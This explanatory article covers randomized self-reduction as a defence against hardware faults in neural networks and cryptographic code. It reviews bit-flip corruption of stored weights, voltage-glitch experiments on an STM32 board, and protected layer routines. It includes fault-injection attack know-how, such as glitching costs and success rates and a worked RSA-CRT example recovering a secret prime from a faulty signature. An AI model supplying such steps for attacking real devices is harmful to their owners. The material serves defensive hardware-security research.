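# Randomized self-reduction, persistent state corruption and integrity checks on neural networks

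## Brief faults, lasting corruption and what a neural network stores

Randomized self-reduction (RSR) is a technique from theoretical computer science for computing a function at one input from its values at other, randomly chosen inputs. For a linear function f, a program picks a random r, computes f(x + r) and f(r), and subtracts to get f(x + r) − f(r) = f(x). It can repeat this several times, with a fresh r each time, and take the majority answer. This makes RSR attractive as a protection against hardware faults, because a voltage dip or stray particle that corrupts one run is unlikely to corrupt the next in the same way, and the majority vote discards the wrong answer.

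The protection assumes that the data stored in memory is correct. All the runs read the same data, which for a neural network includes the weights, the numbers that training produced. If one weight has changed, every run uses the changed value and returns the same wrong answer. How much this matters depends on what the network keeps in memory, how long each item stays there and what overwrites it. The problem is most pressing on microcontrollers, chips costing a few dollars that combine a processor with a small memory and often work unattended where anyone can reach them.

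### Where one inference keeps its data

An inference is one pass of an input through a trained network. In *MicroNets*, Banbury, Zhou and colleagues (2020) ran a keyword spotter, a network that detects spoken commands, on a microcontroller with 320 KB of SRAM and 1 MB of flash. Flash keeps its contents without power, and a running program normally only reads it. SRAM is the working memory, which is fast to write but loses its contents when the power is cut. Unlike a phone, the microcontroller has no external memory beyond these two.

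The weights are stored in flash, along with the biases (constants added to each neuron's sum) and the graph that lists the network's operations. *Quantization and Deployment of Deep Neural Networks on Microcontrollers* (2021) describes the usual process, in which developers export the weights, compile the inference program and write both to the chip's read-only memory together. The weights should then stay the same until the next update, possibly for years. Some designs copy the weights into SRAM at start-up, and the copy lasts until the next restart or reload. Banbury and colleagues gained only about 1% in speed this way, and the copy takes up space needed for the network's intermediate results, which cannot be stored in flash.

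An inference begins when the application writes its input into a buffer in SRAM. The input is a grid of 49 by 10 numbers that describes one second of sound. The runtime software then works through the list of operations. For each operation, the processor loads some weights and inputs into registers, the few storage slots inside the processor. It multiplies them, adds the products to a running sum and writes the result to an output buffer. Other registers hold the addresses of the next weight and the next input. An operand may stay in a register for a few instructions, while a running sum or a base address may stay until its loop ends.

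Activations are the results that pass from layer to layer. Banbury and colleagues used TensorFlow Lite for Microcontrollers as their runtime, and *TensorFlow Lite Micro* (2020) describes how it manages memory. The application gives the runtime one fixed block of SRAM, called the arena. The runtime uses one end for data it needs only during an inference and the other for data that must last as long as the interpreter, the part of the runtime that executes the model. An activation must stay in memory only until the last operation that reads it has finished, and then another layer's output can overwrite it. *Power-Performance Characterization of TinyML Systems* (2026) gives arenas of 70, 105 and 205 KB for three of the MicroNets models, so a good part of a small chip's SRAM may hold data that the next inference will overwrite.

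In the keyword spotter, the long-lived end of the arena took 34 KB. It holds the scales that relate the stored integers to real values, and pointers to buffers and operators. The runtime sets these up during initialization, and nothing refreshes them during normal operation. *Evaluating the Energy Efficiency of NPU-Accelerated Machine Learning Inference on Embedded Microcontrollers* (2025) also places the stack in RAM and the compiled program in flash. There are also control registers, which set such things as the clock. Together these make up the architectural state, the registers and memory contents that a running program can read or depend on.

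| Item | Where it sits | Normal lifetime | What rewrites it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, biases, network graph | Flash | Months or years | A firmware or model update |
| Working copy of the weights, if any | SRAM | Until restart or reload | A fresh copy from flash |
| Scales and pointers | SRAM, long-lived end of the arena | As long as the interpreter | Initialization |
| Activations | SRAM, short-lived end of the arena | Part of one inference | A later layer or the next inference |
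| Operands, running sums, addresses | Registers | A few instructions to one loop | The instructions that follow |
| Program code | Flash | Months or years | A firmware update |
| Clock and device settings | Control registers | Since the last reset | Start-up code |

### How long the cause lasts, and how long the damage

The same physical event has different consequences in different rows of that table. Suppose a particle flips one SRAM cell. If the cell holds an activation, the flip can spoil the current inference, but the next inference overwrites it. If the cell holds a working copy of a weight, the error stays, and a keyword spotter that runs ten times a second makes 36,000 inferences an hour with the wrong weight. A disturbance in a register usually disappears within a few instructions. But if it strikes while the start-up code is copying weights, the processor writes the wrong value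 to SRAM, where it stays for the rest of the session.

The research literature does not use the term "transient" consistently. *MAED* (Ahmadi, Aghapour and colleagues, 2026) defines transient faults as temporary and non-recurring, and its typical example is a bit in memory or a register that unexpectedly changes. *RobustNCL* (Putra, Zhou and Shafique, 2026) also uses "transient faults" for errors in the external memory of a system that keeps learning after deployment, but in its model each faulty bit stays wrong until new data overwrites it. *AFarePart* (2025) likewise classes flips in stored weights as "transient soft errors". The label fits the cause, since a particle strike or a voltage dip is over almost at once, but it can mislead readers about the damage, because running the network again does not correct a corrupted weight.

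"Persistent" also has more than one meaning. *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory* (2026) uses it for stuck-at behaviour caused by ageing or poor retention, where a bit holds one value whatever the program writes. Cryptographers use it for a milder fault, which in *SPFA* (2021) lasts until the device restarts. The original behaviour then returns, and the victim may never learn of the attack.

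JEDEC (2018), the semiconductor industry's standards body, gives a more practical test in its dictionary of terms. It classifies soft errors, which a device can recover from without repair, by what clears them. Rereading corrects a transient soft error. A static soft error persists through repeated reading but can be corrected by rewriting. A power-cycle soft error persists through both and clears only when the power is turned off. By this test, a flipped weight in memory is a static soft error, even if its cause was brief.

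The cause of a fault and the damage it leaves need separate names. A *transient fault* is a disturbance with a brief physical cause, however long its effects last. *Persistent corruption* is a wrong stored value that stays until something overwrites it, reloads it or resets the device. A *permanent fault* is damage to the hardware itself, which rewriting the value does not repair. A transient fault can cause persistent corruption. In *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026) found that a single electromagnetic pulse caused corruption that lasted until they reloaded the model, even when the pulse hit an idle device.

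Restarting a device reloads the weights in SRAM from flash, but if the flash cell has changed, the restart loads the error again. In a system that keeps learning, overwriting a bad value may not remove its effect. Putra and colleagues tested networks that train a separate part for each new task. Bit flips in the parts that had not yet been trained acted as bad starting values and made those parts hard to train later.

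### One flipped bit in an 8-bit weight

Networks on microcontrollers commonly store each weight as an 8-bit integer, a quarter of the size of the 32-bit floating-point number used in training. A scale, one factor shared by many weights, converts the integer back to a real value. The integers use two's complement, a format in which the top bit counts as a negative number:

value = −128·b₇ + 64·b₆ + 32·b₅ + 16·b₄ + 8·b₃ + 4·b₂ + 2·b₁ + b₀

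The weight 3 is stored as 00000011. Flipping the top bit gives 10000011, which is −128 + 2 + 1 = −125. With a scale of 0.01, a weight of 0.03 becomes −1.25. Flipping any one of the other seven bits changes the weight less, giving 2, 1, 7, 11, 19, 35 or 67, from the lowest bit upwards. Flipping bit k always changes the weight by exactly 2ᵏ, so a flip in the top bit changes it by 128 whether the weight was large or small.

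In floating point, by contrast, the sign bit is separate from the rest of the number, so flipping it turns 3.0 into −3.0. Putra and colleagues observe that the effect grows with the size of the weight. Flips in the high exponent bits are worse and can produce enormous values. Such values are easy to notice, and Putra and colleagues' method treats any weight outside the range recorded in the clean network as faulty.

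Corruption is much harder to detect in an 8-bit weight. TensorFlow Lite for Microcontrollers keeps weights in a range symmetric around zero, in practice −127 to 127, so −125 is a legal value. A range check would catch only −128, which a single bit flip can produce from just eight of the 255 legal weights. The usual outcome is silent data corruption, a wrong result with no crash or error message.

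### Accidents and attacks

Some bit flips are accidents, caused by cosmic rays or by particles from the chip's own packaging. *SoK* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of fault injection, recounts an election in which a cosmic ray led a voting system to count 4,096 extra votes. Flipping one bit of a binary counter changes its value by a power of two, and 4,096 is 2¹². The survey also cites the first documented case, from 1975, of four upsets in 17 years of satellite operation. That figure gives some sense of how rarely an accident may affect any one device, though satellite electronics of that era are a poor guide to modern chips.

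*Fault injection* means causing hardware errors on purpose, for testing or attack. The cheapest tools, at roughly $50 to $600 in the survey's estimate, briefly disturb the supply voltage or the clock so that circuits capture a value before the right one has arrived. They affect the whole chip, and the survey gives a success rate of 1.4%. An electromagnetic pulse from a small coil affects one region and requires no change to the board. The equipment costs $4,000 to more than $10,000, and the method succeeds about 2% of the time. Lasers can flip a chosen bit almost every time, but the attacker must first open the chip's package, and precise equipment can cost over $50,000. These rates come from separate experiments on different targets, so they allow only a rough comparison of the methods. Rowhammer needs no physical access. Software repeatedly reads one row of a DRAM chip until cells in neighbouring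 rows lose their charge. This threatens larger systems but not microcontrollers like those in *MicroNets*, which have no DRAM.

*TinyML Security* (Huckelberry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that small devices are exposed to the physical methods because owners leave them in places open to tampering, and that they have only kilobytes of working memory to spare for defences. It still rates fault injection as a medium threat, scoring it 5.7 out of 10 on the assumption that an attack requires physical access and is highly complex.

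An attacker can also look for the bits that matter, whereas a cosmic ray hits a bit at random. Ahmadi and colleagues list one Rowhammer attack that requires flipping 11 to 20 weight bits, chosen with full knowledge of the network.

### Detecting, outvoting, restoring

Detecting an error, getting the right answer despite it and repairing the memory are separate tasks, and a defence may do one without the others. Running a computation twice and comparing the results detects an error but does not show which result is right. A third run allows a majority vote, which gives an answer but does not repair the faulty part. Engineers call the hardware versions dual and triple modular redundancy. Ahmadi and colleagues cite Tesla's self-driving computers as an example of dual redundancy and say that triple redundancy is common in aviation.

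Restoration means writing the correct value back, usually from a *golden copy*, which is a trusted copy of the weights. It does not require detecting an error first. For example, a device that restarts every night reloads the weights in its SRAM whether or not any of them have changed.

Voting among three units can correct a bad weight only if the units don't share the memory that holds it. *NAPER* (2025) applies this principle to an ensemble of models, and can recover from any number of bit flips as long as they affect only one model in each layer. The separate copies need extra storage, which a chip with 1 MB of flash may not have. If one of three copies is bad and isn't repaired, a flip in a second copy can defeat the majority.

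Suppose, for illustration, that a microcontroller runs a network three times and takes a majority vote, and that each attempted glitch succeeds 1.4% of the time. An attacker who glitches each run separately will spoil at least two of them about once in 1,700 tries, and the two wrong answers must also match to win the vote. Corrupting a stored weight takes only one successful glitch, and because all three runs share the same weights, they will agree in every later vote, even when the answer is wrong.

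Some defences replace corrupted weights without recovering the original values. The method in *RobustNCL* replaces an out-of-range weight with zero, the nearest limit of the normal range or the layer's most common value. With one bit in 2,000 flipped, the best variant stayed within 0.5% of the fault-free accuracy in tests with networks that rehearse old examples as they learn. For a classifier, a harmless value can be nearly as good as the original, provided that the corrupted value is abnormal enough to detect.

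Protecting one kind of state does not protect the others. *NAPER* covers stored parameters and relies on other schemes to protect logic circuits, program code and temporary results. The method in *MAED* checks activation functions, the non-linear steps between layers, as the processor computes them. Ahmadi and colleagues recommend combining it with separate protection for the weights.

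## Randomized self-reduction in cryptographic code: the 2024 experiments

Randomized self-reduction was first used in mathematical proofs and later to cope with buggy software. *Learning Randomized Reductions* (Erata, Paradise and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Goldwasser and Micali, who used it in 1984 to show that some encryption schemes are hard to break on average if the underlying problem is hard in the worst case. Rubinfeld, Luby and Blum (1994), in *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems*, used it to build a *self-corrector*, which turns a program that is right on most inputs into one that is right on every input with high probability. In 2024, a team led by Ferhat Erata at Yale tested the same idea on a microcontroller under attack.

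### Correcting a program that is usually right

Suppose a program P should compute f(x) = 3x modulo 7, the remainder after dividing 3x by 7. It works for every input except 2, where it returns 0 instead of 6. Calling P(2) again doesn't help, because it returns 0 every time. A self-corrector uses the identity f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r), with all arithmetic modulo 7. It picks a random r from 0 to 6 and computes P(2 + r) − P(r). With r = 1, this gives P(3) − P(1) = 2 − 3 = −1, which is 6 modulo 7. Only r = 0 and r = 2 lead to a call to P(2), so the other five choices give the right answer, and the most common result over several runs will usually be 6.

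The method works for every x because x + r is uniformly random whatever x is. MIT's lecture notes *Testing & Correcting Linear Functions* prove this in one line by observing that, for any x and any target value, exactly one r makes x + r equal to the target. So x + r and r are each equally likely to be any input, although they always differ by x. If P is wrong on at most 1/8 of inputs, each call fails with probability at most 1/8, and both succeed with probability at least 3/4. The number of repetitions then grows only logarithmically with the reliability the user wants.

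Some functions need more than two calls to the program. To multiply x by y, a corrector splits each number into two random parts and adds up the four products x₁y₁, x₁y₂, x₂y₁ and x₂y₂. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) gives a version for modular multiplication that tolerates errors on 1/16 of inputs and uses 12 ln(1/β) repetitions to keep the chance of a wrong result below β. For β = 0.001, that means 83 repetitions and 332 calls. For a polynomial of degree d over a finite field, d + 1 calls per repetition are enough.

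Warmbrand also requires a corrector to be "different" and "efficient". "Different" means that its own arithmetic must be faster than computing f from scratch, since otherwise it could ignore P and compute f itself. "Efficient" means that the total time, including the calls to P, must stay within a constant factor of P's running time.

The corrector relies on P being right on most inputs, so its inventors paired it with a self-tester. Checking that P(x + y) = P(x) + P(y) for many random x and y doesn't show that P computes the right linear function, because a program that always returns 0 also passes. For the function x mod R, Warmbrand's tester also checks that raising the input by 1 raises the output by 1. The corrector has no such check. As the MIT notes define it, it recovers the linear function closest to P, which may be the wrong one because a changed weight can turn one linear function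 into another.

Self-correction can overcome a permanent defect if the defect affects few inputs. The division circuit of Intel's Pentium processor relied on a table from which its designers had accidentally left out five entries. Pratt (2005), in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, puts the error rate at one in 9 billion random double-precision divisions. Repeating an affected division on the same chip gives the same wrong answer. But x/y = (xr)/(yr), so a corrector can multiply both numbers by a random r and divide the products. The new division will almost certainly avoid the missing entries, though rounding may change the last digits. Blum and Wasserman (1996), in *Reflections on the Pentium Division Bug*, proposed building checkers and correctors into processors to handle wrong multiplications and divisions, whatever their cause, throughout a chip's life.

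### The countermeasure step by step

The attacker in Erata, Chiu and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Use of Random Self-Reducibility in Cryptographic Code against Physical Attacks*, has physical access to the device. The attacker can disturb the supply voltage repeatedly, causing the processor to skip or corrupt instructions, and can also measure the power it draws. The defence wraps a single operation P, such as a modular exponentiation, and treats it as a black box. It has five steps:

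1. Split the input x into c random shares that add up to x. The program draws the first c − 1 shares at random and chooses the last to make the sum come out right.
2. Call P once on each share.
3. Combine the c results into one answer, using the identity for that operation.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 until there are n answers, with a fresh split each time.
5. Return the majority answer.

To compute 3⁵ modulo 7 with c = 2, for example, the program might split the exponent 5 into 4 and 1. The calls return 3⁴ = 4 and 3¹ = 3 modulo 7, and their product is 12, or 5 modulo 7. The next run might split 5 into 2 and 3. The calls then return different values, 2 and 6, but their product is again 12, so the answer is still 5.

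The defence can protect only operations for which someone has found such an identity. *Systematic Use of Random Self-Reducibility against Physical Attacks*, a longer preprint by Erata, Chiu and colleagues (2024), lists identities for eleven operations, including matrix multiplication, the main operation in a neural network. For decades experts had to derive these identities by hand. The 2026 paper *Learning Randomized Reductions* automates the search. The best version of its method uses a language model to propose new kinds of query, and it found identities for 64 of 80 scientific and machine-learning functions.

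### What the vote guarantees

Let ε be the highest probability with which the attacker can make one call fail. A run is correct if all its c calls are correct. The probability that at least one call fails is at most the sum of their individual failure probabilities, which is at most cε, so the run is correct with probability at least 1 − cε. With ε = 0.01 and c = 2, this bound is 0.98. The argument so far does not require the calls to be independent.

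The next step does need independence. Suppose each run is wrong with probability q = 0.02, whatever happens to the others. Three runs have a wrong majority if two or three of them fail:

3q²(1 − q) + q³ = 0.001176 + 0.000008 ≈ 0.0012

For five runs, at least three must fail:

10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵ ≈ 0.00008

The experiments used ten runs, with which the right answer would fail to win more than half the votes less than once in a million times. Modular multiplication is slightly less reliable because each run makes four calls. A run is then right with probability at least 0.96, and the risk of failure with three runs rises to about 0.0047.

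The real risk should be lower, because wrong answers that differ from one another split the vote. How much lower depends on the voting code. Erata and colleagues describe a function that returns the most frequent value, but they implement it with the Boyer–Moore algorithm, which is reliable only if one value has more than half the votes. The algorithm goes through the list with one candidate and one counter. It raises the counter when a value matches the candidate, lowers it when the value differs, and takes the next value as the new candidate when the counter is at zero. Given two right answers followed by three different wrong ones, it returns the last wrong one.

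To choose n in general, Erata and colleagues use a Chernoff bound, a standard limit on how far a sum of independent random events is likely to stray from its average. If each run is right with probability p, the chance of a wrong majority is at most δ when

n = 2p ln(1/δ) / (p − 1/2)²

Substituting p = 1 − cε gives

n = 2(1 − cε) ln(1/δ) / (1/2 − cε)²

Both versions of the paper instead print (εc/2)² as the denominator, which does not follow from the general formula. For ε = 0.01, c = 2 and δ = 0.001, the derived formula gives 59 runs and the printed one about 135,000. The printed formula also wrongly requires more runs as the attacker gets weaker. Even the derived formula is far too cautious here, because the exact calculation above shows that five runs are enough. The error does not affect the experiments, in which the team set n to 10.

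### Where independence comes from

In the original setting, the program and its bad inputs are fixed, so the corrector's random numbers determine which calls fail. The corrector draws fresh random numbers for each run, which makes the runs independent without any assumption about the outside world.

On a device under attack, failures depend on when a glitch arrives and what it hits. The corrector controls neither, so Erata and colleagues have to assume that fault injections are independent of each other. The random inputs then contribute nothing to the voting bound. The same argument would apply to a program that called P ten times on the original x and took a vote, with a failure probability of ε per run instead of cε.

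Randomization also helps protect against attackers who infer secrets from a chip's power use. Plain repetition can make such attacks easier, because the chip processes the same secret values several times. With random shares, those values change on every run. The experiments used a statistical test in which scores beyond about ±4.5 indicate a leak. The highest score for the remainder operation fell from 415.7 to 4.12. For the number theoretic transform (NTT), a relative of the Fourier transform that works on whole numbers, it fell from 417.7 to 7.69, still above the threshold. Randomization also helps against faults that affect only certain inputs, as in the Pentium.

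The runs are not independent if they share something that can go wrong. For instance, a glitch may change x before the first split or disturb the vote after the last run. A similar problem arises in N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same function and the system compares the outputs. Lipton (2015), in *Cryptography And Quicksand*, notes that this method assumes the versions have different errors, which appears not to be true in practice.

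Lipton also argues that a cryptographic function should keep no state, meaning that nothing it remembers should affect its answers. His example is a random-number generator that works properly until 1 January 2016 and then switches to a method that is easy to break. The generator would pass every test before that date. A program that called it ten times in the following year would get the weak method every time, no matter how it randomized its inputs. Lipton suggests running such functions in a sandbox that prevents them from storing anything.

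### The voltage-glitch test

For the fault experiments, Erata and colleagues used a development board with an STM32F407, a microcontroller whose ARM Cortex-M4 core runs at 168 MHz. The board sent a signal when it reached the code under attack. A commercial glitching device then waited for a set time and changed the supply voltage for up to 100 nanoseconds, or about 17 clock cycles. The team varied the wait and the duration of the glitch and tried each combination five times, for 1,280 trials per function. Each trial ended with a correct output, a faulty one or a board reset. Any incorrect output counted as faulty, even if it would have been useless to an attacker.

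The six targets were four basic operations and two complete algorithms. One of the algorithms was key generation for Kyber, an encryption scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other was RSA-CRT, a fast way of computing RSA digital signatures.

| Operation | Faulty outputs, unprotected | Faulty outputs, protected | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular exponentiation | 165 | 9 | 94.55% |
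| Modular multiplication | 168 | 1 | 99.4% |
| Number theoretic transform | 63 | 5 | 92.06% |
| Polynomial multiplication | 196 | 14 | 92.86% |
| RSA-CRT signature | 168 | 7 | 95.83% |
| Kyber key generation | 172 | 4 | 97.67% |

The average reduction was 95.4%, which is strong evidence that the complete defence works against brief glitches on a real chip. The result does not show how much the randomization contributed, because the team compared the defence with unprotected code and did not test ten ordinary repetitions with a vote.

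The timing of the glitches also affects the percentages. Protected code runs longer. For modular multiplication, the team spread its glitches over a window about 60 times as long for the protected version as for the unprotected one. For RSA-CRT, the plotted windows are equally long, so the glitches reached a smaller share of the protected computation. An attacker who knew when the vote took place could aim at it and might do better than these figures suggest.

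For RSA-CRT, even a few faulty outputs matter. The algorithm computes one half of the signature modulo a secret prime p and the other half modulo a secret prime q, then combines them. Anyone who learns p or q can work out the private key. For example, if p = 11 and q = 5, the public modulus N is 55. With a public exponent of 3, the correct signature of the message 2 is 18, because 18³ leaves remainder 2 on division by 55. Its halves are 7 modulo 11 and 3 modulo 5. If a glitch changes the 7 to 8, the combined signature becomes 8, which is still right modulo 5 but wrong modulo 11. The attacker computes 8³ − 2 = 510 and finds that the greatest common divisor of 510 and 55 is 5, which is the secret prime q.

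A single faulty signature can therefore reveal the key. Protection lowered the rate of faulty outputs from about one in 8 trials to one in 183, but an attacker with an automated glitching device could still obtain one quickly. Some of those outputs may have been useless for the attack. However, the defence also covers only the two exponentiations, not the step that combines their results. In the example, that step adds 3 × 5 to the half-signature 3 to get 18. If a glitch turns the multiplier 3 into 1, the result is again 8, and the same calculation reveals q.

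### Faults that the vote did not remove

Across the six targets, 40 faulty outputs remained, more than one would expect with voting. The two timing settings imply one glitch per trial, and a glitch lasting 17 clock cycles should spoil at most one of the ten runs, leaving the other nine to outvote it. Erata and colleagues do not break the faults down by cause, but independent failures in several runs are an unlikely explanation. The glitch more probably hit something outside the individual runs, such as the vote or unprotected code, or damaged something that later runs also used.

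In one example of such damage, glitches sometimes broke memory allocation without crashing the board. A C program requests memory through a function called malloc, which keeps records in RAM of the blocks it has allocated. If a glitch corrupts those records or makes a request fail, the program may go on to use memory that was not properly allocated to it. The researchers generally reset the board when this happened and did not study the result further. But in some cases the fault passed silently into the next operation and the board kept running, and they counted these as successful attacks. They suggested that broken allocations could lead to new kinds of attack, which they left for future work.

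The experiments also included a conventional check on the voting loop. After the loop ends, the program verifies that it completed all its runs and resets the board if it did not. The check guards against a glitch that makes the processor leave the loop early, and it reduced faults by 4.56% on average.

### The reset before each experiment

Erata and colleagues reset the board before every experiment "to avoid data cross-contamination". This made sense for their purpose because they wanted to measure how often a glitch with given settings produced a faulty output, and leftover damage from one trial would have distorted the count in the next. After a reset, the start-up code restores the initial values of the program's variables in RAM, so if a glitch had altered a stored modulus or malloc's records, the next trial would normally have begun with good values.

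The reset also removed any evidence of how long damage lasts. If a glitch corrupted a value in RAM that every later computation reads, it could add at most one faulty output to the experiment's table before the reset cleared it. The same glitch could spoil thousands of results on a device that ran for months without restarting, but the table would not show this difference.

The 95.4% figure therefore applies to the first output after a glitch on a freshly started board. It does not measure protection against corruption that carries over from one computation to the next, which Kučerák, Breier and Hou observed on other hardware. To look for such corruption on the STM32F407, an experimenter would have to glitch the board once, leave it running and check its outputs for later inputs without glitching it again.

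## Randomized self-reduction in neural-network code

The operations that Erata and colleagues protected in 2024 use modular arithmetic, in which the identities hold exactly. Most of a neural network's computation is multiplication and addition, so the method carries over to these operations fairly well. The non-linear functions and rounding steps in between are harder to protect.

*Fault Injection Attacks and Countermeasures on TinyML Algorithms*, by Anthony Etim and nine colleagues, including Ferhat Erata, has already applied the method to small networks. HOST, the IEEE's symposium on hardware security, scheduled the paper for 5 May and named it the best student paper (HOST, 2026). In *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection*, Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues (2026) report that the earlier work covers the sigmoid function, matrix–vector products, matrix–matrix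 products and convolution. They do not give its fault rates or running times, but they built and tested two protected routines of their own.

### Matrix products and convolution

A fully connected layer multiplies its input x, a list of numbers, by a matrix of weights W. The product is linear in x, so for any random list r of the same length

Wx = W(x + r) − Wr

An output with weights 3 and −2 and inputs 5 and 4 has the correct sum 15 − 8 = 7. With r = (1, 6), the program computes 3·6 − 2·10 = −2 for the inputs plus r and 3·1 − 2·6 = −9 for r alone, and the difference is again 7.

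A convolution slides a small grid of weights over the input and computes a weighted sum at each position. Each of these sums is linear too, so the same formula works with a random grid as large as the input. For a product of two matrices, the program can randomize both factors, at the price of four multiplications:

AB = (A + R)(B + S) − (A + R)S − R(B + S) + RS

If the program treats Wx + b as a single operation and calls it twice, the subtraction cancels the bias b. The program must add b in only one of the two calls, or after the subtraction.

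Rounding causes more trouble, because a typical 8-bit layer routine multiplies each sum by a scale, rounds the result and clips it to 8 bits before returning it. Suppose the scale is 0.1 and the true sum is 14, so that the layer should round 1.4 to 1. A randomized run might compute the sum as 26 − 12. The routine would round 2.6 to 3 and 1.2 to 1, giving a difference of 2. To avoid this error, the program has to subtract the full sums before scaling. Developers therefore have to change the inside of the library routine, whereas the cryptographic defence could treat the operation as a black box. The scaling, rounding and clipping also remain unprotected.

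A layer with 256 inputs and 64 outputs normally takes 16,384 multiplications. One randomized run takes twice as many, plus 256 additions to form x + r and 64 subtractions at the end. Doing two such runs to compare their results takes four times as many multiplications as the normal layer. Sharif, Mueller-Gritschneder and colleagues took run-time overhead into account when they proposed three other techniques for protecting small networks from random soft errors, one of them designed for fully connected layers.

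### The sigmoid

The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Although the function is not linear, the automated search in *Learning Randomized Reductions* found an identity for it from 15 random samples. Erata and colleagues believe this is the first known reduction for the sigmoid.

The identity follows from the odds, the ratio of σ(x) to 1 − σ(x):

σ(x) / (1 − σ(x)) = eˣ

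Write A for σ(x + r) and B for σ(r). Because eˣ = eˣ⁺ʳ / eʳ, the odds at x are the odds at x + r divided by the odds at r:

eˣ = A(1 − B) / (B(1 − A))

Since σ(x) = eˣ / (1 + eˣ), substituting this expression gives

σ(x) = A(1 − B) / (A + B − 2AB)

For example, suppose x has odds of 2 and r has odds of 3. Then x + r has odds of 6, so A = 6/7 and B = 3/4. The numerator is 6/28 and the denominator is 9/28, which gives σ(x) = 2/3, the correct probability for odds of 2.

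The hyperbolic tangent, another common activation function, has a similar formula. If A is now tanh(x + r) and B is tanh(r), the addition formula for tanh gives tanh(x) = (A − B)/(1 − AB). The search found nothing for tanh when it could use only the five standard queries, such as x + r and x·r, but it found the addition formula once a language model could propose further terms.

Erata and colleagues suggest computing σ(r) in advance and storing it, which leaves one sigmoid call per input. That would suit a weak device, but it fixes r. A program that repeated the calculation would send the same x + r to the same routine every time and lose the benefit of fresh random inputs.

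### Rounding and overflow

The sigmoid identity holds in exact arithmetic but can give large errors with 8-bit numbers. Suppose the network stores sigmoid outputs in steps of 1/256, up to a maximum of 255/256. With x = 2 and r = 8, the program computes σ(10) and σ(8), and both are stored as 255/256. The formula always returns 1/2 when the two values are equal, but σ(2) is about 0.88, so the result is wrong even though the hardware worked correctly.

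Keeping r small avoids this, but then x + r stays close to x. A self-corrector needs queries uniformly distributed over all possible inputs. That is possible for integers modulo a fixed number, but no uniform distribution covers all the real numbers. Erata and colleagues drew their samples from −10 to 10, so an input of 9 leads to queries anywhere from −1 to 19. The self-corrector's guarantee therefore holds only approximately. This matters less for brief glitches, because the voting bound depends on the faults being independent anyway.

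Floating-point numbers have a milder version of the problem. A 32-bit float holds about seven significant digits, so adding a large r to a small x loses some of the digits of x. With x = 0.1, (x + r) − r is about 0.09998 when r = 1000 and about 0.10001 when r = 500. Two correct runs would therefore fail an exact comparison, and several correct runs could disagree in a vote.

*A note on "achieving security, robust cheating resistance, and high-efficiency"* (2016) raises the same objection to a scheme for checking matrix products computed by a cloud service. The scheme's equation holds over a finite field, a finite set of numbers with exact arithmetic, such as the integers modulo 7. In floating point, each operation can add a small relative error, and the total error grows with the size of the matrices.

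The usual remedy is a tolerance, which also lets small faults through. Ahmadi and colleagues needed one for their sigmoid check, which uses the odds equation without randomization. The program computes y = σ(x) and tests whether y/(1 − y) equals eˣ. It gets eˣ by taking the series terms it has already calculated for e⁻ˣ and adding them with positive signs. The test therefore added only 0.13% to the running time on an 8-bit microcontroller. In simulations with a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁴, it caught between 92% and 99.9% of injected faults, depending on their type and number. Many injected faults had little or no effect on the output.

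They also clipped the inputs to between −3 and 3 to keep the series accurate. This changes the function, because the sigmoid's output then stays between about 0.05 and 0.95. A network trained with the ordinary sigmoid might lose accuracy as a result.

For a vote among floating-point results, taking the median is safer than looking for the most common value. If more than half the runs are correct to within a small error, the median is too.

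Integer arithmetic avoids rounding but can overflow. An 8-bit input ranges from −128 to 127. With x = 100 and r = 60, the sum of 160 wraps around to −96. For a weight of 3, the program would then compute 3·(−96) − 3·60 = −468 instead of 3·100 = 300. If the code clamps the sum at 127 instead of letting it wrap, the result is 201. Storing x + r in 16 bits solves this when r also fits in 8 bits. The running sum can wrap around at 32 bits as long as the final answer fits in 32 bits, because addition, subtraction and multiplication remain exact modulo 2³².

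### Operations without a convenient identity

ReLU, the most common activation function in small networks, returns x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. If the random shift r is −10, ReLU(x + r) and ReLU(r) are both 0 whether x is 3 or 5, so no formula can recover ReLU(x) from those two values alone. The program could also use x, but ReLU is so simple that it might as well compute the function again.

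There is a way to randomize the numbers by rewriting ReLU as a comparison:

ReLU(x) = max(x + r, r) − r

Erata and colleagues include a similar property of softmax, which turns a network's final scores into probabilities, among their reductions. Adding the same r to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. But scores of 5 and 3 remain 2 apart whatever r is, so a program that fails whenever two scores differ by 2 would fail on every randomized query for that input. These identities change the values the processor handles without spreading the queries over all possible inputs.

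Erata and colleagues point out that a function may have a reduction even if their automated search found none, since the search considered only a limited set of formulas. The search verified its results with exact algebra, so developers would still have to test a verified identity under the target device's rounding.

If a function has no good identity, a program can check another property of its output. Ahmadi and colleagues compute both ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). For any x other than 0, exactly one should be positive, so a sum of 0 reveals an attack that forces ReLU to return 0. This doubles the number of ReLU evaluations. The check also accepts any nonzero sum, so it would miss a fault that changed 4 into 5.

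Hommes and colleagues describe a softmax check that the probabilities add up to about 1. With ten outputs in steps of 1/256, rounding alone can move the total by about 0.02. The check would miss a fault that swapped two probabilities, even if the swap made the network choose the wrong class. Another defence starts the running total in softmax at a random value and checks that the loop has run the expected number of times.

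### A protected copy and a protected multiply-accumulate

Hommes and colleagues applied the method to two low-level operations on an ARM Cortex-M4, the same type of processor core as in the 2024 experiments. The first was memcpy, the standard C function for copying memory. Copying is the identity function, f(x) = x, and their reduction is x = (x + r) − r. For each byte, the protected version works as follows:

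1. Load the byte, add a random number and subtract it again.
2. Load the same byte a second time and do the same with another random number.
3. Compare the two results and raise an alarm if they differ.
4. Store the result at the destination.
5. Read the destination back and raise an alarm if it does not match.

The program reads the destination back because a fault can also hit the store instruction, after the first comparison. This check confirms only that the destination matches what the program loaded, so it would not detect a source byte that was already wrong. The published code uses 14 instructions to do what otherwise takes one load and one store.

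The random numbers contribute little here. In the 2024 defence, the program calls the protected operation on randomized inputs, but in this copy the processor loads the plain byte before adding r. If one load returns a wrong value, adding and subtracting r doesn't change the error. The alarm goes off because the other load returned a different value, so two ordinary loads and a comparison should catch the same fault.

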